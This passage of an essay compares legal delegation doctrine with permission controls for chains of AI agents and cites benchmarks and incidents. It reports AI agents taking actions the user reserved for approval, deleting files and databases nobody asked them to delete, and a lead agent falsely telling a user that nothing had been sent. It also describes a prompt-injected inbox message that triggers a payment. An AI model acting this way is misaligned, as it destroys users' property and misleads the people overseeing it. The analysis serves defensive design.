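Kagan's answer works when each step stays within its own limit, but the steps may be less independent than she suggests. The FCC can check the Administrator's estimates because it has detailed rules to check them against. If Congress had told the FCC only to "improve phone service", the FCC would have had little basis for rejecting any recommendation. Vague guidance at the first step makes supervision harder at the second. Kagan could reply that the statute did contain guidance. That defends her result well, but it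 is a weaker defense of the claim that the two questions never affect each other.

The distinction between one axis and two matters for AI agents because successive handoffs often affect the same limit. Suppose each agent treats the spending ceiling it receives as approximate and allows the next agent to exceed it by 10%. The owner's $20,000 ceiling becomes $22,000 after one handoff, $24,200 after two and $26,620 after three. Someone who compares each message only with the previous one will find a 10% difference each time and may approve them all. These handoffs compound like the double protection in *Free Enterprise Fund*, so Kagan's answer would not justify them.

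A limit can also disappear when agents reword it as they pass it on. Suppose an owner tells her agent to pay nothing until she approves. The agent tells a sub-agent to prepare payments "for approval", and the sub-agent tells another to finish each payment "once approved". The last agent may take a successful check of the bank details as the approval. The payment would then go out without the owner's approval, even though each message resembled the one before it.

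Oldham's theory would at least prompt someone to look at the whole chain. But it gives no measure of how much delegation is too much, so a developer could not tell whether two cautious handoffs were worse than one careless one. The developer would do better to compare every handoff with the owner's original instruction. If no agent may exceed the original $20,000, ten handoffs cannot raise that limit. More handoffs may still cause mistakes, as agents forget or misread what they were told, but developers would have to measure how often that happens.

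### An agent that approves every result

Suppose the invoice agent divides the 40 invoices among four sub-agents and collects their results. Developers call such an agent an orchestrating agent. The invoice agent has the final say over what goes on the owner's list of payments, but it approves everything by default.

Under default approval, a sub-agent's result might take effect unless the orchestrating agent objects within ten seconds. If the orchestrating agent never reads the results, this arrangement fails Kagan's standard. The FCC's 14-day period began after the agency had reviewed the figures and published its own decision, so her opinion doesn't support treating silence alone as approval.

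The orchestrating agent might instead have to mark each result as approved. On a literal reading this passes, since nothing takes effect without its approval, but it would probably fail Williams's ban on rubber-stamping. Williams's standard is the better one for software because an AI agent's approval, unlike an official's signature, makes no new person responsible for the result. Even a commissioner who signs without reading is a known person whom Congress can question and the President can replace. An orchestrating agent's approval protects the owner only to the extent that it catches mistakes.

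Kagan was right that 40 approvals out of 40 prove little, because all the results may have been correct. A developer can learn more by planting errors in ten invoices and counting how many the orchestrating agent rejects, an experiment that would be hard to run on the FCC. If the agent approves nine of the ten, its final say is mostly a formality.

The orchestrating agent also needs evidence it can check. The FCC receives supporting documents with the Administrator's projections, whereas a sub-agent in Claude Code sends back a summary. An agent that sees only "All ten invoices match" cannot tell whether that is true. Sub-agents should return the invoice, the purchase order and any difference between them. Rechecking every invoice would lose much of the benefit of delegation, so the orchestrating agent could recheck a sample of routine invoices and every invoice with new bank details.

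An agency can also let the other body's decisions take effect at once and review them later. American courts disagree about whether that is enough supervision. Under a federal horseracing law, a private authority can investigate people and impose fines, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can reverse a penalty afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fifth Circuit found this review inadequate because penalties take effect immediately unless the FTC or an administrative judge suspends them. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law against a challenge to the whole scheme, partly because the FTC could make rules requiring the authority to seek permission first. Requests for the Supreme Court to decide the matter were pending in September 2026.

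The Fifth Circuit's concern is the more serious one for payments, because a payment can be harder to undo than a penalty. Later review is fine for a table of invoice totals, because anyone can correct it before it causes harm.

Even a careful orchestrating agent can approve only what the owner left to it. The owner kept the decision to pay the invoices, so everything the agent sends her is a recommendation. If she sees 40 results marked "approved", she may assume that someone has opened the invoices, when the orchestrating agent only assumed that its sub-agents had. Each approval should therefore come with a record of what the approver checked.

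## Limits on sub-delegation that software can enforce

Courts usually rule on a delegation after someone has acted under it. But software can check an agent's authority when the agent asks to use a tool, and can refuse the request before the tool runs.

The check on sub-delegation has to run outside the language model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes what can go wrong otherwise. A user lets an agent summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment, and the agent passes it to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own permission was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. A line in the prompt forbidding payments might have prevented this, but models don't always follow such instructions. A separate program between the agent and the payment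 tool can apply the same rule to every request.

### Recording who authorized whom

That program needs to know what the user allowed. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to record it by extending two systems that websites already use. OAuth lets one service use a person's account at another, as when a calendar reads flight bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a provider that confirms who the person is. For the invoice owner, the proposal would work like this:

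1. She signs in with the identity provider, which issues a signed token (a small digital certificate) that identifies her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider, or the company that makes the agent does this for her. The agent gets its own token, which can also describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a third token, the delegation token. It refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
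4. The agent presents the tokens to her bank. The bank confirms that they are genuine and belong together, and that the request falls within the permission.

The delegation token resembles a President's written assignment of a function to an official. South and colleagues point out that it also reduces the need for the doctrine of apparent authority, because outsiders can check an agent's actual authority. If the owner's agent orders a service she never wanted, the verification firm can check the token before accepting the order. A firm that didn't check might find it harder to argue later that it reasonably believed she had approved.

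The third step is the hardest because someone has to turn the owner's wishes into rules a program can apply, and people disagree about what a phrase like "sensitive data" covers. South and colleagues would have a language model translate the owner's words into a list of files and permitted operations, which she corrects and approves. They prefer limiting resources to limiting tasks, because a program can list resources, while tasks are too open-ended. But the owner may miss a mistake in a long list, and the identity provider may learn which services her agent visits.

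They suggest a similar exchange between agents. A project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes what the user allowed. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation of that permission, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either the user or the first agent approves it. If the first agent approves, the exchange can catch a misunderstanding, but it adds nothing to the user's consent.

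### Narrowing the scope at each handoff

Recording a chain of delegation doesn't limit what the agents in it can do. As Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents*, an existing OAuth extension can already list every party a permission has passed through, but it doesn't attenuate the permission by calculating a smaller one for each new agent.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a research prototype that enforces attenuation by comparing lists. A program outside the agents keeps a grant for each agent, which lists its purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to and the number of further handoffs it may make. When an agent wants to start a sub-agent, the program compares the proposed grant with the agent's own and refuses the handoff if the new grant contains anything extra. Canceling a grant also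 cancels every grant that came from it, so a sub-agent that starts late can't continue a job the owner has called off.

This is Locke's principle that nobody can transfer more power than he has. The prototype applies it more strictly than the law does. It has no equivalent of apparent authority, so an outsider's reasonable belief that an agent is authorized can't make up for a missing permission.

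### A maximum number of handoffs

An owner can also limit how many times agents may pass a task on. *Overlaying Governance* includes a depth limit, written K, among six types of delegation. If K is 0, the agent may not delegate. If K is 1, it may pass the task on once, but the recipient may not pass it on again. The other types give an agent all of a person's permissions, some of them, permissions that depend on a condition or a deadline, or permissions that several people must approve.

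Legal rules on sub-delegation also imply values of K. In the law of agency, K is 0 by default, with exceptions. Under the Catholic canon on subdelegated power, permission to delegate normally means a K of 1. Claude Code's built-in limit corresponds to a K of 5.

A fixed limit on handoffs can't accommodate the law's exceptions. With K at 0, the owner's agent couldn't ask the bank's agent to hold a fraudulent payment while the owner was on a plane, although agency law would allow it. The limit is also the same no matter who receives the task, although one handoff to a stranger can be riskier than four between copies of the same model.

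*Overlaying Governance* explains how to build a depth limit but leaves it out of its core model, which instead requires every agent's access to trace back to a person. An agent may open a file only if an unbroken chain of current delegations leads to someone who may open that file, and only while the agent is working in the right part of the organization. If that person loses access, so do all the agents below them in the chain.

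Merrill's rule that officials must trace their power to a statute is similar but stricter. Applied to agents, it would require the owner to authorize each handoff, whereas an agent in this model can add a link to the chain on its own. The chain shows that her agents can access only what she can access, but it doesn't show that she agreed to use them.

### The invoice chain with two handoffs allowed

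Suppose the owner allows two handoffs and lists the verification firm as a permitted recipient. Her agent gives ten of the 40 invoices to a checking sub-agent, which asks the firm's agent about three bank accounts. The permissions shrink at each step:

| Agent | May read | May do | Payments it may prepare | Handoffs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's agent | 40 invoices, purchase orders, all suppliers' bank details | Compare, prepare payments, consult the firm | $20,000 | 2 |
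| Checking sub-agent | 10 invoices with their orders and bank details | Compare, prepare payments, consult the firm | $6,000 | 1 |
| Verification firm's agent | 3 suppliers' names and account numbers | Report who owns each account | $0 | 0 |

The firm's agent confirms two accounts but can't identify who holds the third, so it tries to pass the question to an agent at a credit bureau. The software refuses because this would be the third handoff and the firm's agent has none left, even though the bureau would need only one account number. The firm's agent reports two answers and one open question. The owner's agent leaves out the invoice for the third account, which delays it, and tells the owner why.

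But it has protected her less than it seems. As Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge, such a program controls only the requests that pass through it. It can deny the credit bureau access to the owner's files, but the firm already has the three account numbers and could send them to the bureau from its own computers. To prevent that, she needs a contract like the one Article 28 requires between data processors.

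### The principal chain and its budget

Muruaga combines a record of the chain, attenuation and a set of numerical limits in one system. The record is a list called the principal chain:

C = ⟨p₀, p₁, …, pₙ⟩

Here p₀ is the human, and each later member received its authority from the one before it. In the invoice case, p₀ is the owner, p₁ is her agent, p₂ is the checking sub-agent, and p₃ is the firm's agent.

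Each member has a scope S = (R, A, D, X), where R stands for resources, A for types of action, D for classes of data and X for combinations of actions that are forbidden even if each is allowed alone. A new agent's scope comes from combining the previous agent's scope with the scope of the new agent's role:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

The symbol ⊓ keeps only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, but keeps every forbidden combination that appears in either:

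S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

So each delegation along the chain can only remove permissions or add prohibitions. A typical rule forbids reading confidential records and then sending a message outside the organization. That rule would stop the checking sub-agent from consulting the verification firm at all. Muruaga allows exceptions only if someone declares them before the job starts, so the owner decides whether to share bank details, rather than an agent halfway through the work.

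If an agent tries to pass on a permission it doesn't have, this formula drops that permission and lets the handoff continue, while *DelegateGuard* refuses the whole handoff. Dropping the permission lets the work continue, but refusal seems better where money is involved because it alerts someone to the mistake.

The numerical limits form the delegation budget:

B = (δ_max, β_max, ρ_max, σ_max, κ, cost_max)

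In order, these limit the number of handoffs, the total potential damage, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of different domains and the cost of computing. The surrounding software sets the limits at the start, and agents can't negotiate them. A limit may decrease along the chain of delegation but never increase.

The damage limit works through scores. Whoever sets up the system gives each resource r a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. The resources an agent can still reach are those in its scope whose score fits within the unused part of the budget:

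BR_max(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_consumed(pᵢ)}

For example, suppose the limit is 1 and the agents have used 0.7. A folder of invoices with a score of 0.1 is still within reach, but a bank account with a score of 0.5 is not. A new sub-agent starts with at least the amount its parent has used:

β_consumed(pᵢ) ≥ β_consumed(pᵢ₋₁)

An agent therefore can't get a fresh budget by starting a sub-agent. Muruaga proves from these rules that the set of reachable resources never grows from one member of the chain to the next, though it may stay the same.

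The closest legal counterpart is the numeric cap that Consumers' Research wanted the Supreme Court to require for the Universal Service Fund. Justice Kagan found a cap unnecessary because judges can work out what "sufficient" means from the rest of a statute, but a program that only compares values needs a number. Somebody also has to decide whether a bank account scores 0.5 or 0.2, and the proof does not help with that decision.

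### Five sub-agents and one ceiling

In the earlier example of ceilings that grew by 10% at each handoff, attenuation would block the first increase. But total spending can also multiply when one agent delegates to several sub-agents, each with its own ceiling.

Suppose the owner drops her approval step and lets her agent pay up to $20,000. The agent divides the 40 invoices among five sub-agents and gives each the same $20,000 limit. No handoff has raised the limit, yet together the sub-agents can spend 5 × $20,000 = $100,000. If each started five more on the same terms, those 25 agents could spend $500,000. Muruaga's proof doesn't rule this out, because it compares each agent only with the one above it, not with the others at its own level.

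One solution is to divide the money and give each sub-agent $4,000. This is safe but inflexible, since a sub-agent with $5,500 of genuine invoices would have to stop while another had $3,000 unspent.

A shared budget avoids the waste. Let B be the owner's ceiling, s the amount all the sub-agents have spent so far and x the payment one of them wants to make. The software allows the payment only if

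s + x ≤ B

and then adds x to s. Say the first three sub-agents ask for $7,000, $6,000 and $4,500, which brings the total to $17,500. The fourth asks for $3,500. That would make $21,000, so the software refuses. The fifth asks for $2,000 and gets it, for a total of $19,500.

The software must finish updating the spending total for one request before it checks the next. Otherwise two sub-agents could both read a total of $17,500, each spend $2,000 and bring it to $21,500. Muruaga's system likewise updates its budget before each action goes ahead.

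It doesn't track how much of the owner's money is spent, though. Its cost limit covers computing, and it doesn't generally check the details of a tool call, such as the amount of a payment. The payment tool or the bank would have to keep a running total. Google's payment protocol AP2 offers a partial solution. Tomašev and colleagues describe its "mandates", signed permissions that let an agent spend money and limit how much the principal can lose. That limit would cover the five sub-agents' combined spending only if they all drew on the same mandate.

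If the owner keeps her approval step, the software can enforce it too. For actions above a chosen level of risk, Muruaga requires a token that works once and only for the exact action she approved. A token for paying a supplier $1,240 can't be used to pay $12,400 or to pay a different account. In the earlier chain where "for approval" became "once approved", the last agent would have had no token, and the payment would have failed.

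### Permission to grant permissions

An agent may use a permission well and still be a poor judge of which other agents should have it, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest "meta-permissions", which control what an agent may grant to others. The permissions an agent may grant should be a subset of those it may use, and a sub-agent should receive nothing outside that subset. Simple attenuation lets an agent grant any permission it may use.

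The difference matters if the verification firm offers to test an account by sending it $500. The checking sub-agent may prepare payments of up to $6,000, so attenuation would let it give the firm permission to prepare a $500 payment. The owner can prevent this by letting her agents pass on permission to read documents but not to prepare payments.

Agency law also separates the authority to do something from the authority to appoint someone else to do it. Meta-permissions apply that distinction to each power separately, which is more precise than a general right to appoint subagents. But a list of meta-permissions can't cover the other forms of consent that a court would accept, such as a custom the owner knows well.

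Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent that can't judge a recipient should have an outside verifier examine and approve the planned transfer. The Senate similarly confirms most of the officials to whom a President may assign functions, although it examines each person once and the verifier would examine each transfer. The verifier should have nothing to gain from its decision, so a firm that sells account checks, for example, should not approve its own appointment.

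For long chains, they propose "liability firebreaks", fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. An agent that accepts liability is placed much like a data processor under Article 28, but this is useful only if a company that can pay damages is answerable for the agent. The second option would suit the invoice owner better, with the agent stopping to ask her just before her suppliers' details leave her own software.

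### Purpose and content

All these checks compare a request with a list, without assessing the request's purpose. Locke limited his general's power by its purpose, and judges reason the same way when they interpret a statute. The *DelegateGuard* prototype records a purpose, but only as a text label. It accepts "contract.summarize/format" as part of "contract.summarize" because the first label begins with the second, regardless of what the sub-agent is doing.

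Suppose the checking sub-agent may send account numbers to the verification firm, and it adds the owner's payroll to the same message. If it doesn't declare the extra data, a permission check will pass the message, because the sender, operation and destination are all permitted. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that permission checks that don't read a message's content can't stop every misuse of a channel an agent is allowed to use. Catching the payroll would take a second program that reads the message, and that program could wrongly block messages the owner wanted to send.

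The software also enforces a careless first grant exactly as written. If the owner allows any destination, it permits every handoff to a stranger. A court might read such a broad permission narrowly, as the English court did with the mine manager's power to borrow. *DelegateGuard* partly makes up for this by requiring a user's confirmation or a company rule before anyone adds a new outside destination. This is a small version of the major questions doctrine, with the advantage that the major questions are listed before a dispute arises.

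### What is in use and what is only proposed

OAuth and OpenID Connect are widely used, and the large cloud companies already restrict what agents can do. According to Surapani and colleagues, Amazon's service limits the groups of actions an agent may perform, Google's ties a separate credential to each tool, and Microsoft's gives the agent an identity and a role. These controls can stop a checking sub-agent from reaching the payment system. But none of them records which task a request belongs to, and the service at the end of the chain receives the agent's identity but no record of what the human allowed.

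Tomašev and colleagues report that MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, gives an agent either full use of a tool or none, and has no rules for long delegation chains. They suggest tokens that each agent in a chain can restrict further, for example to read-only access to a single folder. The tokens build on macaroons, an older type of credential, and are meant as an illustration, not a finished design. Their meta-permissions and outside verifiers are also only proposals.

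The remaining systems are research projects. South and colleagues describe how delegation tokens would work with existing sign-in systems and leave many details to later work. *Overlaying Governance* has code that runs on an open-source permission system, and its developers tested that code on artificial data. Muruaga's system and *DelegateGuard* also have code, but Muruaga reports no results from real deployments.

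A practical difficulty helps explain the gap between the proposals and the products. Surapani and colleagues observe that a check placed close to the model has more information about the task but less power to block an action, while a check at the bank is hard to avoid but has little information about the task. For example, the bank can refuse a payment above a limit, but it can't tell that the owner wanted to see the invoice first unless her instruction comes with the request.

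## What tests and incidents show about authority in chains of agents

Popular tools for building agents often don't block unauthorized actions, so a principal has to rely on the agents to respect her limits. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, asked whether four of these tools, on their default settings, would contain a sub-agent that an attacker had taken over. The toolkits LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in way to contain it. The MCP standard did slightly better because its July 2026 rules tie each credential to one server, but it doesn't narrow permissions at each handoff or record which agent delegated to which.

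Dantuluri and Sundi ran their attack only on LangGraph and judged the others from their code or specifications. Their company also sells access controls for agents. Their finding is still easy to believe, since none of the three toolkits is presented as managing authorization. Their simulation is weaker evidence. A compromised sub-agent with a shared credential could take all 8,100 available actions, compared with an average of 1.5 under their own system, but the first figure was guaranteed because the shared credential allowed every action.

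Most business owners also need to know what agents do when nobody is attacking them.

### 600 office tasks with reserved actions

*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 600 harmless office tasks in which the user asks for some work and requires her approval for other actions. In one, which closely resembles the invoice example, the agents must check pending payments against purchase orders and prepare a batch. They have the tools to issue payments, email suppliers and post to the ledger, but may not do any of these until the user approves. A typical task requires approval for about three actions, nearly all of them irreversible, and contains nothing meant to trick the agents.

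The tasks are synthetic and in English, and each comes with explicit limits. The benchmark therefore measures whether agents respect a user's limits on what they do, not whether the user agreed to the use of sub-agents.

Xu and colleagues compared nine ways of organizing agents. In the simplest, one agent does everything. Three are peer networks, in which two, four or eight agents pass the work among themselves. Three are hierarchies, in which a lead agent divides the task among workers, either directly or through one or two layers of supervisors. The last two give specialized roles to the agents in a four-peer network and in a two-level hierarchy. The table shows averages for five models with no added protection. A task counts as completed only if the agents finished every required step.

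| Arrangement | Agents | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Two peers | 2 | 87.0% | 0.8% |
| Four peers | 4 | 86.3% | 0.8% |
| Eight peers | 8 | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| One-level hierarchy | 3 | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three-level hierarchy | 15 | 98.6% | 19.8% |

With the specialized arrangements included, peer networks completed 86.1% of tasks and took unauthorized actions in 0.7%. Hierarchies completed 97.1% and took unauthorized actions in 11.7%. Out of 100 tasks, a two-level hierarchy would complete about 13 more than a single agent and take unauthorized actions in about 11 more. Adding a third level is a much worse tradeoff, since it raises completion by less than half a percentage point and unauthorized actions by 8.1 points.

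The specialized two-level hierarchy included a worker whose only job was to check the others' work against the user's constraints. The hierarchy still overstepped in 12.6% of tasks, slightly more often than the same hierarchy without specialists.

Peer networks can leak information even though they look safe in the table. Eight peers running DeepSeek V4 Flash took a reserved action in only 1.2% of tasks, but in 18.0% they let sensitive content reach someone the user hadn't allowed to see it. The leak rate would matter more to an owner worried about her suppliers' bank details.

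### Is depth the cause?

Xu and colleagues warn that their deeper hierarchies also had more agents, handoffs and tool calls, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a single agent made about 7 tool calls per task and a three-level hierarchy made about 90. More calls give agents more chances to overstep, but the share of calls that were unauthorized also rose, from roughly 0.1% to 1.2%, so the extra calls can't fully explain the increase in unauthorized calls.

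The instructions also differed. Supervisors had to call any workspace tool that still seemed useful before finishing, and workers had to complete their part of the job "end-to-end". Peers had no similar instructions. The supervisor and worker instructions may have raised both the completion rate and the number of unauthorized actions, and a hierarchy with more cautious instructions might do better.

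The results are a good reason to distrust deep hierarchies built like these. But they only indirectly support a fixed limit on handoffs, and can't show whether the limit should be one or five. Claude Code allows longer chains than any in the test.

### Where the user's limit gets lost

It would be natural to expect a limit to wear away a little at each handoff. Suppose every handoff preserves it with a probability of 0.9. The chance that it survives three handoffs is then

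0.9³ ≈ 0.73

and the losses are spread fairly evenly, with 37% at the first handoff, 33% at the second and 30% at the third.

The data don't look like this. Xu and colleagues had a language model read the messages between agents and judge whether each one preserved, weakened or omitted the user's limit. In three-level hierarchies, 72% of losses came at the first handoff, 7% at the second and 21% at the third or later. Across all the multi-agent arrangements, the first handoff accounted for 88%. (The published number of losses for one model, Qwen3.7 Plus, is far higher than its loss rate implies, but leaving that model out only lowers the figure to 87%.)

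So a developer who can inspect only one message should choose the first, in which the lead agent restates the user's request. Treating the lead agent as Congress also makes that agent responsible for being clear. But a better message template may not be enough. The hierarchies' instructions already required every handoff to include a section for the user's authorization boundary, and supervisors still left the limit out.

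Later handoffs can also fail, as in a task about a child's immunization record. The user wanted the agents to prepare the record for a school but send nothing until a nurse had reviewed it. The lead agent passed this on correctly. A supervisor below it then sent empty messages to two workers, which worked out the goal for themselves and each sent the record to the school. Another branch received the instruction not to send anything and stopped at a draft. The lead agent then incorrectly told the user that nothing had been sent.

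However, lost limits explain only some of the unauthorized actions. In three-level hierarchies, four of the five models took unauthorized actions in an average of 24.5% of tasks, but the judge found a lost limit in only 3.6% of tasks. This means the judge found no lost limit in at least 85% of the tasks where these models overstepped. The judge missed about one lost limit in six when Xu and colleagues compared it with human reviewers, which is far too few to explain the difference.

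These agents apparently received the limit and overstepped it anyway. Clearer messages would do little to prevent this, and they are all that the intelligible-principle test could require. A court would say that such an agent had exceeded its authority, and the practical remedy is a check that can block the action.

### A strong lead agent with cheaper workers

The fifth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did the opposite. All-Sol teams lost the user's limit in 45% of multi-agent runs, far more than any other model, but took unauthorized actions in only 0.6%. The workers were usually cautious enough not to do what the incomplete message allowed.

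Running a frontier model at every level is expensive, so Xu and colleagues also tried Sol as the lead agent with the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano in every other position. In hierarchies, all-Sol teams took unauthorized actions in 1.0% of tasks, all-Nano teams in 9.4%, and mixed teams in 24.9%. Xu and colleagues conclude that Sol leaves the limit out of the instructions it passes on, and that Nano, which is less cautious than Sol, acts on the instructions that remain.

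That can't fully explain the result. In one-level hierarchies, where Sol gave orders directly to Nano workers, the limit got lost in 57.0% of runs, but the workers overstepped in only 2.7% of tasks, against 6.0% for all-Nano teams. Overstepping jumped to 32.0% when a second level put Nano supervisors between Sol and the workers. The model used in the middle of the chain may matter as much as the one used at the end.

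The Sol results also rest on fewer tasks than Xu and colleagues report. They describe 90,000 runs, with all 600 tasks in every condition. But dividing the all-Sol teams' total token use by their average per run gives 200 tasks per condition, and all the rates for those teams are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 tasks. A rate of 1.0% therefore means two tasks. The difference between 1.0% and 24.9% is still far too large to be due to chance.

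The good safety record of the model the invoice owner chose is poor evidence that a team will be safe when that model only gives orders to another model. Story's point about substitutes applies even though the same company made both models.

Delegation can raise or lower compliance with harmful requests, depending on the model. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 49 openly harmful requests, adding a subordinate agent raised the rate of full compliance from 31% to 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2 but lowered it from 20% to 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

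### Two ways to preserve the limit

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. In both, a separate AI agent first reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes one rule for each tool. The rule specifies what the tool may be used on and whether the agents may use it now, only after approval, or never. A program then compares every tool call with the rules and allows it, refuses it or asks the user to confirm.

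In one remedy, the program always consults the original rules, P₀, which are stored where the working agents can't change them. In the other, it consults rules that are narrowed at each handoff, and a language model decides how far to narrow them for the next agent's job.

The program then judges each call by Pₖ, the rules that reached the agent making it. Averaged over the eight multi-agent arrangements, the results were:

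| Models | Unauthorized actions: no remedy | Original rules | Narrowed rules | Change in completion: original rules | Narrowed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% | +0.7 points | −6.5 points |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | −1.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | +1.1 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
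| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | −4.5 | −36.3 |

Narrowed rules almost eliminated unauthorized actions, but they also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the task required, compared with at most 3.5% under the original rules. Narrowing the rules also took more computation.

Narrowing caused trouble because the model doing it had to guess which permissions later agents would need, without seeing the user's request. When it passed on too few, no later agent could restore the missing ones. This isn't a flaw in attenuation itself, which lets an agent pass on every permission it received. If every agent had done so, Pₖ would have equaled P₀ and the two remedies would have produced the same verdicts.

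Xu and colleagues' remedies each resemble a legal doctrine, though they don't make the comparison themselves. Checking against the original rules resembles Merrill's rule that officials must trace each power to a statute, while narrowing applies Locke's limit on what anyone can transfer. Checking did better here because the user's own words stayed available throughout, and a program can consult them before every action.

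No task in the benchmark tests how well this works when the user's instruction is as vague as "Sort out the suppliers".

Most of the unauthorized actions that remained under the original rules occurred because the test automatically approved every confirmation request. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the results as though the user had refused every request, unauthorized actions fell to 0.1% or less for every model. Completion dropped by another 5.8 points for Sol and by no more than 1.1 points for the others. Gemini's rate of unauthorized actions would have fallen only from 7.2% to 5.2% if the user had approved every request, but to zero if the user had refused them all. Most of the protection therefore depends on how carefully someone reads the requests.

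### How carefully users read approval requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The approval rate may be high only because there was little to reject, a point Justice Kagan made about the phone fund, so it doesn't prove that users are careless.

A better test is to show people dangerous requests and count how many they stop. The blog of Hyrax, a software vendor, describes such a test by Anthropic. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier blocked 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing most prompts with automatic review, so it had a reason to want this outcome. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by "approval fatigue",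 a term from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes before it starts work. Some of these users must have just wanted the job done differently, but people still seem to engage more with a plan than with the fiftieth prompt. This suggests that the agent should ask the invoice owner about sub-agents once, at the start, in a plan that names the verification firm and the bank details the firm would receive. Her approval would also be closer to the prior authorization that Article 28 of the GDPR requires.

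Frequent approval prompts can lead users to abandon protection altogether. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 would have needed a person's approval. Some users avoid these interruptions by switching to "Full Access" mode, in which the computer enforces no limits. A sizable minority of users within OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer could write.

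OpenAI has a second agent review these requests in the user's place. It approved 713 of the 720. In tests, it stopped 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. That is much better than a tired person would do, but the reviewer's approval is only a prediction of what the user would want, and the user has consented at most to the reviewer, not to the particular action.

### The Codex deletions of July 2026

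OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026, and within days Codex users reported that it had deleted their files. 鹭羽 (2026), in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*, recounts two of the complaints. Matt Shumer, founder of the startup OthersideAI, lost almost everything on his Mac. When he asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had caused a serious loss of data and had stopped the process, but many files were already gone. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, asked for a small set of test data. The agent produced it, ran some tests, and then deleted his production database during a cleanup nobody had requested. He had made a manual backup an hour earlier.

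Thibault Sottiaux, who runs Codex at OpenAI, said in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces that the deletions mostly happened when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to make HOME, the name programs use to find a user's personal folder, refer to a temporary folder, but deleted the personal folder by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI knew of only "a handful" of cases and called them extremely rare. According to Techzine, Sottiaux accepted that the model shouldn't behave this way even when a user has deliberately turned the protections off.

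It isn't clear whether sub-delegation contributed to the deletion. Xu and colleagues write that a user asked Codex to clean up one project folder and that a sub-agent issued the deletion, but Sottiaux's statement doesn't mention a sub-agent. One could have been involved, because Sol has an "ultra" mode that hands work to other models, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports. A single agent could also have made the same mistake.

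The deletions are better evidence of the difference between access and authority. Users in full access mode had given the agent the ability to delete anything on their computers, but they hadn't asked it to delete their personal folders, and no reasonable agent could have thought they wanted that.

OpenAI had seen a related problem before the release. A user asked Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. When it couldn't find them, it chose 5, 6 and 7, shut down what was running on them and deleted their working files. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's explanation is that the model is too eager to finish and treats an action as permitted unless the user has clearly forbidden it. The FCC made much the same argument about its statute's silence, and Judge Williams rejected it.

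eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that OpenAI's tests had found Sol slightly less reliable than its predecessor at leaving protected data alone, though serious failures were uncommon. OpenAI later told Codex not to reuse system names such as HOME, strengthened its checks on risky deletions and added safety training, according to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*.

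Similar accidents have happened with other models. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an almost identical mistake by Anthropic's model. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd*, a Codex user, lasertiger, complained that an agent running the newer GPT-6 Sol had wrecked a server it was only supposed to restart, at a cost of more than $10,000, though this is one customer's account.

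Neither a limit on handoffs nor attenuation would have stopped a lone agent with full access. A check against the user's request might have, since permission to clean up a project folder doesn't extend to the personal folder that contains it. But the check would have needed to determine what HOME referred to at that moment, because a program that read only the text of the command could have classified it as removing a temporary folder.

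## The authority structure that courts assume and AI systems lack

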